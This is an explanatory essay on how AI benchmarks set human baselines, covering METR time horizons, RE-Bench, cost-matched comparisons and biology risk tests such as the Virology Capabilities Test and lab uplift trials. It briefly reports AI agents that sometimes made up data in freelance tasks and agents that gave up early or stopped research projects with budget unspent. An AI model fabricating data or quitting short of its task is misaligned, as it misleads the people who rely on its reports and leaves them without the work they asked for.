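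Pay matters most when the task depends on wanting to win. *M3-BENCH* (2026) uses games in which players' interests partly conflict, and its human baseline calls for 50 crowdworkers to play all 24 games on the same interface as the models. If they receive no performance bonus, the paper lists that as a limitation, because people may cooperate or take risks more freely when playing for worthless points than for money. Epoch AI offered prizes of up to $1,000 to the top teams and $150 to the other participants.

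### The same questions and the same marking

Some benchmarks take their human scores from older research. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on behavioural experiments, took nearly all of its baselines from published studies, and no human participants have yet done its versions of the tasks. Its picture-recognition test is probably easier than the original, so people would likely score above the published baseline. An agent that beats that baseline has not necessarily done better than a person would on the same pictures.

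Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't always help. Epoch AI's contest had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so it reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average human score to about 30%. But the same method gave about 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment works.

Errors in the answer key can favour trained systems. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues found a SuperGLUE question asking whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of answers from the same source may pick up patterns that lead it to the official answer.

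The first version of SQuAD, a reading test, scored people by comparing one worker's answer with other workers' answers. Someone who chose a slightly different stretch of text could therefore lose marks even if the choice was reasonable.

### Average, median or best?

Suppose five experts score 52, 58, 61, 70 and 84 on a test, and a model scores 75. The experts' average is 65, their median is 61 and their best score is 84. The model is therefore ahead of the typical expert in the group but behind the best one.

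With only five people, the average itself is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true average 95% of the time, is

average ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), n is the number of people and t is a multiplier that is larger for small groups. Here s is 12.4 and t is 2.78, so the interval is 65 ± 15.5, or roughly 50 to 80. The model's 75 lies inside it, so these results don't establish that the model beats the average expert.

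Testing more people narrows the interval, but it also tends to raise the best score. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same and the scores followed a bell curve, the results would look like this:

| Experts tested | 95% interval for the average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 to 80 | 79 |
| 20 | 59 to 71 | 88 |
| 50 | 61 to 69 | 93 |

With 20 experts, the model's 75 would be clearly above the average. But beating the best expert tested is much harder with 50 experts than with five, even if the experts are no more able. The interval also depends on random sampling, and five colleagues from one laboratory are not a random sample of experts.

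In *AppSci-Bench* too, the result depends on whether the agent is compared with the average human score or the best one. The agent's average score was below the better person's on six of the seven tasks and below the average of the two people on four. It was below the weaker person's on two and tied it on one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify the human figure if it is neither an average nor the same kind of figure as the model's.

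Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model's average over six runs with the best human attempt on each task. This put the model at a disadvantage, yet Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, measured by computing time. Their 95% interval for that figure, 1.15 to 4.37, covers variation among tasks and among the model's runs, but not variation in the human results. Each task had an average of only three experts, so another group might have set a noticeably higher or lower standard.

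### One attempt or ten?

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A person who solves it 60% of the time is twice as likely to succeed on each attempt, but would look worse if a tester compared the model's ten attempts with the person's one. With three independent attempts, the person would have a 94% chance of solving it at least once.

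The 97% figure is relevant only if the user can try again and someone can tell which answer is right. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run ten versions of a program and keep one that passes. A patient who receives ten different answers about a drug dose usually can't tell which is correct, and picking one at random would be right 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a 30% chance of solving each problem. A model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven averages 30% too, but after ten attempts it will still have solved only 30% of them. So testers should measure success over repeated attempts instead of calculating it from an average.

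The eight teams in Epoch AI's contest solved 19% of the problems on average, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, the second figure would have been about 81%. It was lower because some problems were much harder than others.

O4-mini solved 22% of the problems, which was less than one problem out of 23 above the average team but below the eight teams combined. Epoch AI points out that combining the teams gave people about eight attempts while the model had one. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score for the contest is between 20% and 30%.

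### When the human testers use AI

Epoch AI's contest banned generative AI, but such a ban is hard to enforce on people working at home. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen workers use language models. The true number of affected studies may be higher, because AI-written answers are hard to recognise. An earlier estimate put the share of crowdworkers relying on language models to produce text at 30% to 40%. Nine respondents used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which did not forbid it.

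Workers who secretly use a model can raise or lower the measured human score. Suppose unaided people would get 60% of questions right, and a third of the workers copy their answers from a model. If the model gets 80% right, the human score rises to about 67%, and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 13. If the model gets only 30% right, the human score falls to 50%.

The usual precautions against AI use have limits. The signs of it that the 44 researchers most often cited were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast answers, but a careful worker can avoid both. Warnings may give people the idea, and blocking copy and paste slows cheating but doesn't prevent it. For a baseline that matters, it is probably safest to test people in a supervised room, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3, even if this means testing fewer of them.

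Other studies openly let people use AI. In *AppSci-Bench*, people could use the same model as the agent, and they probably helped in part by asking the simulated client more questions. They uncovered 83% of the requirements that the client revealed only when asked, while Opus 4.8 working alone uncovered 59%.

Jaffe and Sherburn let their experts use an AI to write and run code, but not to design experiments or interpret results. This setup suits a claim about research judgement because both sides had the same help with everything except that judgement.

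### Should tests measure people working with AI?

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues for more testing of people and AI as a team. Benchmarks influence what developers build, and tests that set an AI alone against a person alone reward systems that replace workers. Such tests can also miss skills that matter in shared work, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping a person learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the team less effective, because people found it harder to judge when to trust the AI.

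The argument about teamwork is stronger than the one about jobs. Kulveit and colleagues draw on economic theory about technologies that replace or assist workers, but they offer little direct evidence that choosing different benchmarks would change which of the two developers build. Tests of an AI on its own can also measure some collaborative abilities. *AppSci-Bench*, for example, counts the requirements an agent finds out.

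Testing teams is slow and expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the people are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore keep standalone tests for quick screening, use simulated people while developers refine a system, and use real participants mainly to test systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably don't reproduce the tiredness, biases and variety of real ones.

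An unaided baseline is still needed. Suppose experts solve 50% of a set of problems alone, an AI solves 70% alone, and experts with the AI solve 65%. With the AI, the experts score 15 points higher than they do alone, but 5 points lower than the AI does alone. A test needs all three conditions to show both differences. Kulveit and colleagues include all three in their proposed trial on software problems, with separate groups for people who work alongside the AI and people who take turns with it.

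An unaided baseline also changes less over time. If people are allowed to use the latest model, their score can rise with every release, and an AI that improves just as quickly will seem to make no progress against them. For dangerous abilities, testers need to know what people could already do without the model. They often measure this with an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have an AI's help with people who don't.

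But unaided baselines are getting harder to collect. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to repeat a study of how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first study, which used AI tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, developers who had also been in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more.

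METR considers the new result unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so METR thinks it understates the benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It is also considering a return to fixed tasks, so that developers can't hold back the ones they least want to do by hand.

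## How should time, cost and prior knowledge be matched?

METR has timed developers to find out how much AI helps them, but its best-known work uses human completion times to measure what AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. How a two-hour horizon compares with a person working for two hours depends on who that person is, what they already know and how METR treats failed attempts.

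### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a few seconds. People took 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to speed up a tool for testing financial trades.

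METR first times skilled people on each task. For most of the longer tasks, these were contractors working in the same software environment as the AI agents. If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For times of one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of their product, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the models' results better.

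An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

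Suppose the best fit for an agent is h = 4 hours and β = 1. The curve then gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The real models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had the longest 50% horizon, about 110 minutes.

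The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks close to the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

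The horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. In follow-up work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve seeing and operating a computer screen.

### Newcomers and employees

An AI looks better when the people it is compared with are slower. If they took twice as long on every task, the AI's horizon would double, even though the AI had done nothing differently.

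People can be slow because they are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues gave some real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both its maintainers and outside contractors. On the only four issues with times from both groups, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in about five minutes and a contractor in 93, while the AI models of the time failed all 30 attempts. In general, the models did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would.

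METR therefore compares a horizon with what a new hire or freelancer could do, not with what someone who knows the project could do. But dividing METR's published horizons by 5 or 18 would be a mistake, because four issues are very little evidence and METR designed its test tasks to be self-contained, which would reduce an insider's advantage. METR does think its human times are probably too long because insiders would be faster, but it doesn't say by how much.

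*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that choosing tasks that need little background avoids the problem of matching prior knowledge. It argues that most programming depends on knowing the project, so METR should test people who know it, on tasks where that knowledge helps. The objection is right if the claim is that AI can replace a company's own programmers, but someone new to the project is the right comparison if the claim is that AI can replace a freelancer hired for a single job.

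A test against insiders would also have to give the AI a fair chance to learn about the project, for example from its documents and past discussions. Even then, the two sides would start with different gaps in knowledge. METR's contractors often didn't know the project's tools. The models had that knowledge but struggled with how the parts of a large codebase fit together.

In a recent test at Epoch AI, the result depended on whether models were compared with employees or contractors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. An organisation that would otherwise have paid a contractor for that analysis could reasonably have used either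 model, but the result is no reason to give either one an employee's job.

### Which human attempts count?

People made 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR excludes the failures when it estimates how long a task takes. Suppose one person finishes a task in three hours and four others give up after six. METR would rate it as a three-hour task, though most people would need more than six hours. Excluding failures makes tasks look shorter, which shortens the AI's time horizon. The effect is probably largest for the longest tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

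*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The geometric mean also disadvantages the AI, because ordinary averages would lengthen the human times by about 25%, according to METR. METR's choice of people favours the AI, because top engineers would be faster than its contractors.

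Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task with a better chance of a bonus.

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 also gave up prematurely, in half of the 32 failed attempts they examined. Those attempts count against the model, while a person who gives up has no effect on the task's rating.

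Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method for models to people, fitting a curve to their successes and failures, and got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, shorter than o3's. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider the figure artificially low and attribute much of the gap to the pay scheme.

Another proposal is to drop the fixed 50% mark, compare human and AI success rates at each task length, and find the length up to which the AI succeeds more often. In METR's data, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones, because the contractors' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

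This is a more natural way to ask whether an AI has caught up with people, since neither side has to meet an arbitrary standard, but the answer depends heavily on how motivated the people were. Claude Opus 4.5's curve is almost parallel to the human one, so the two don't cross until 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. On the human curve, METR's contractors have about a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-paid people had a 50% chance, the crossing point would fall to 36 minutes. METR would need to pay people to persist with long tasks before this method could show whether Claude was ahead on nearly everything or only on short jobs.

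### Does the trend survive?

METR puts more trust in the trend than in any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If every human time were ten times too long, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would then reach any given horizon about 3.3 doublings, or about two years, later than estimated.

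An error in the doubling time changes the forecast much more than an error in the horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, which would have to double eight times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. With a doubling time of 218 days, that would take 4.8 years. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

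ErnestScribbler's results support METR on this. In one variation, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The argument is weaker if the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In a later analysis, METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest ratings are likely to be ones that METR overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The correction would hardly affect older models, so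 recent progress would look slower.

An error in the opposite direction is also possible. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. After METR expanded its task collection, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

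Equal steps on the chart would not be equally hard even if the timings were perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult the tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

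The horizons of the strongest models are also very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

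In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It published its next major update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

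### Equal time

Testers can also give people and AI the same amount of time and compare how well they do. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, shows how much the time limit matters. One problem is to make a training program run faster, and another is to repair a deliberately damaged language model.

In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with human experts on these problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The time limit therefore determined which group appeared better at this work.

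This is probably because an agent can read the instructions and start writing code almost immediately. People need longer to understand the problem, but the experts then made better use of the extra hours.

Later models have overturned the eight-hour result. In METR's work on time horizons, an agent passes a RE-Bench problem if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in 4% of its attempts and o3 in 40%. On each of four problems where its predecessor had been less reliable, Opus 4.6 passed in 86% to 100% of its attempts. The human experts were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores a little.

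Extra time helps only if the agent uses it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate money for experiments. The aim was a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the credit unspent. They could see how much remained, and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and no review had recommended acceptance. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results and clearly rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and harness, and most of the same problems appeared.

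Stopping early should count against an agent if the claim is that it can run a research project alone, because a researcher has to judge when the work is good enough. Stopping early matters less if the claim is that the agent could do the work under supervision, since a supervisor could tell it to try something else. The study also can't show that people would do better in the same time, because the original authors had worked on their questions for months and no human team got six days and the same budget.

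### Equal money or equal actions

AI agents are often so much faster and cheaper than people that one attempt each is hardly an equal use of time or money. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four AI agents on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents were at least 88.3% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, but their work was worse and they sometimes made up data. At those rates, an agent could make about eight attempts in the time a person takes to make one, or 10 to 26 attempts for the same money.

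Suppose a person takes four hours over a task, costs $400, performs 900 actions and succeeds 60% of the time. An agent takes half an hour, costs $20, performs 30 actions and succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent's attempts are independent and anyone can recognise a correct result at once, its chance of at least one success depends on what the tester makes equal:

| What is equal | Agent's attempts | Chance of at least one success |
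|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1 | 20% |
| Clock time | 8 | 83% |
| Money | 20 | 99% |
| Number of actions | 30 | 99.9% |

The person is ahead only when each side gets one attempt, though real agents gain less from repeated attempts because they fail some tasks every time.

Checking the results also takes time and money. If someone paid $100 an hour needs 12 minutes to check each attempt, each attempt costs $40 in total. The same $400 then pays for ten attempts, which give an 89% chance of success. If the agent has to wait for each check before it tries again, only five attempts fit into four hours, and the chance falls to 67%, not far above the person's 60%.

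METR recorded that maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each proposed fix for issues in its own repository. If an agent succeeds half the time, they would spend about seven minutes checking for every usable fix. That is worthwhile for a job that would take them 20 minutes, but probably not for one that would take them five, though simple fixes are also quicker to check.

For an employer's decision, it is usually best to compare people and AI at equal cost, but the result changes with wages and prices. Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the pay of a Google engineer. At that rate, more than 80% of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. The share would be lower if the AI were compared with a cheaper freelancer.

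Actions are the hardest to match. In Wang and colleagues' study, people performed an average of 5,831.1 actions per task and agents 33.8, a ratio of about 173 to 1. Merging many of the human actions, such as consecutive key presses, lowered the human average to 981.1 and the ratio to about 29 to 1. Even the merged actions aren't comparable to an agent's, because a person might type a short phrase in one action while an agent writes a whole file. Counting actions makes more sense in a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, where people and agents choose from the same moves.

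When people work with AI, testers can instead match the hours the person spends actively working. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers each spent up to eight hours of active work trying to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Neither figure includes time when the AI ran while the person slept. This measure suits a laboratory that is short of researchers, but one that is short of computing power would also need to know how much computing power each model used.

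## What does it show when a model outscores expert biologists?

AI developers test new models for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and they usually compare the scores with those of human experts. How alarming a higher score is depends on the danger the developer has in mind. Anthropic uses two thresholds in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how it tested the model. A model with CB-1 capabilities could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". The CB-2 threshold is for "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic considers such talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

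OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It gave ChatGPT agent the same rating in July 2025 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares them with scientists who have PhDs, and reported in 2025 that models had surpassed these scientists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

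These thresholds are about what people could do with a model, so a test score is only indirect evidence. Luca Righetti, who helped run a large trial of AI assistance in the laboratory, wrote for METR (2026) that until recently, companies could point to models doing worse than experts as a reason to rule out serious risk. Models now beat the experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies need another way to find out how much a model would help someone.

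### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, the 322 questions cover practical knowledge, including tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. The test focuses on methods that could serve both research and misuse, and leaves out openly hazardous material.

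Many of the questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. One might show a photograph of unhealthy-looking cells, describe how a researcher handled them and list 4 to 10 possible explanations. An answer scores only if it includes all the true explanations and no false ones.

The experts answered questions from their own areas of virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

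The table compares the experts' average score with the models' scores. The figures for o1 and o3 appear in Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, and the later ones come from SecureBio's own tests.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 35% |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52% |
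| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |

In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialties. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored all of them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro already had. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that Sol beat every expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests.

### Why did the experts score so low?

The virologists' average of 22% is low partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't mean that they fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets the whole question right 0.78^6, or about 22.5%, of the time. A model that judges 87% of the statements correctly would get 43% of the questions right, nearly twice the expert's score, though it is only 9 percentage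 points more accurate on each statement.

The choice of questions can also lower the human score. People who write difficult benchmarks often prefer questions that other experts get wrong. Suppose experts answer 100 draft questions correctly 80% of the time and another 100 only 20% of the time, so they average 50%. If the writers try each question on one expert and keep the ones that the expert misses, they will keep about 20 of the easier questions and 80 of the harder ones, and the next expert will score only 32%. A model that had a 50% chance on every question would still score 50%, so the selection gives it an 18-point lead over experts it had tied with on the draft.

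Experts may also score low because they disagree with the answer key. Two good virologists may respond to the same failed experiment differently, but only one response can match the key. To check for this, the organisers could let several virologists discuss each question without a time limit and see whether they agreed on the official answer.

The time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues probably lowered the experts' scores too. A virologist whose experiment fails can think about it for days, ask a colleague and run a small test. The test's conditions are reasonable for comparing how well a model and a virologist can quickly answer an unfamiliar problem, but a model that gives better quick answers could still do worse than a laboratory team with a week to work on the problem.

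Matching questions to specialties favours the experts, since an expert in one family of viruses would probably do worse on the whole test. But it also leaves some experts with few questions, which makes their individual scores unreliable. On World Class Biology, another of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Someone who normally gets half the questions right would get both right a quarter of the time.

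None of this is likely to reverse the result for quick written answers. Sol scored nearly two and a half times the virologists' average, and it also beat every expert on three other tests. It is harder to tell whether those answers would help someone doing lab work.

### Novices at a computer

Uplift studies address that question by testing people with and without an AI's help. The word "uplift" can hide differences between these studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because the word does not specify how a study works, what quantity it estimates or in which direction the effect goes.

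Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, took the knowledge tests, alternating between using several leading models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, each did longer tasks under one of these two conditions.

On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. They also answered only 60 of the questions, and with about 60 answers in each condition, chance alone could move a score of 27.7% by about 11 points either way. Their lead over the experts is therefore weak evidence. The gap between 5.1% and 27.7% is much too large for chance to explain.

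These scores also show a flaw in the old way of ruling out risk, which was to check that a model scored below experts. Such a model could still help a novice. One that scored 15%, for example, would have done worse than the experts but could have tripled a novice's score.

In the study, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline result is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the 4.16 figure as if it described accuracy.

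The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the participants were not using the models to their full ability. A dangerous user might have the same difficulty, but could also learn to copy the model's answer.

### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest evidence about physical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading models as well as the internet, and gave the other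 76 only the internet.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed a core sequence that represented the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Staff gave safety training but no technical guidance, and those assessing the samples did not know which group each one came from. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual filters on dangerous topics.

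Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, more people reached the step with models than without.

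The result surprised many forecasters. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast was a 27% success rate on the core sequence with models and 12% without.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. If models had tripled the odds, it would have detected the effect 73% of the time.

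A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it is compatible with a slightly lower chance of success, no effect or a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which is another reason to treat the estimate as provisional.

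Other laboratory evidence is limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had never done such work, but the pilot had too few participants to be conclusive.

### How can a good adviser make so little difference?

A benchmark question already contains much of an expert's work. Someone has noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A novice looking at a cloudy dish may not know that anything is wrong, or which detail to mention. Hong and colleagues also point out that novices may not recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

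Some knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, though a novice still needs practice to apply what it shows.

Finally, a long procedure can hide small improvements. Suppose a novice must complete three tasks and has a 40% chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.4^3, or 6.4%. If a model raises each chance to 45%, the overall chance rises to 9.1%. In a group of 77 people, that means about seven successes instead of five, which is too small a difference for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck.

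Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that the trial underestimated the models. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although models can help interpret photographs of experiments. Righetti accepts that such trials measure the user's skill as well as the model's ability. Users may also get better, and other developers may build tools that make the models easier to use. The models are now well out of date, since the trial ended before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 existed.

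The evidence on users' skill is mixed. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped much. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. A better test would add a third group, in which each novice worked with someone who was skilled at using models but knew no biology. If that group did much better, poor elicitation would explain much of the disappointing result.

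The trial was also easier than real life in some ways. The laboratory was fully equipped and stocked, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A novice working outside such a laboratory would face further obstacles, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of how often a malicious novice would succeed.

The trial is more direct evidence about CB-1 than the VCT because it measures what people with little experience can do with a model's help. Neither provides much evidence about CB-2, since both concern established methods and replacing rare experts would require new research. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs who had the model scored 0.64 on written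 plans, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully viable. These scores are evidence that the model helps experts plan, but not that it improves their laboratory work.

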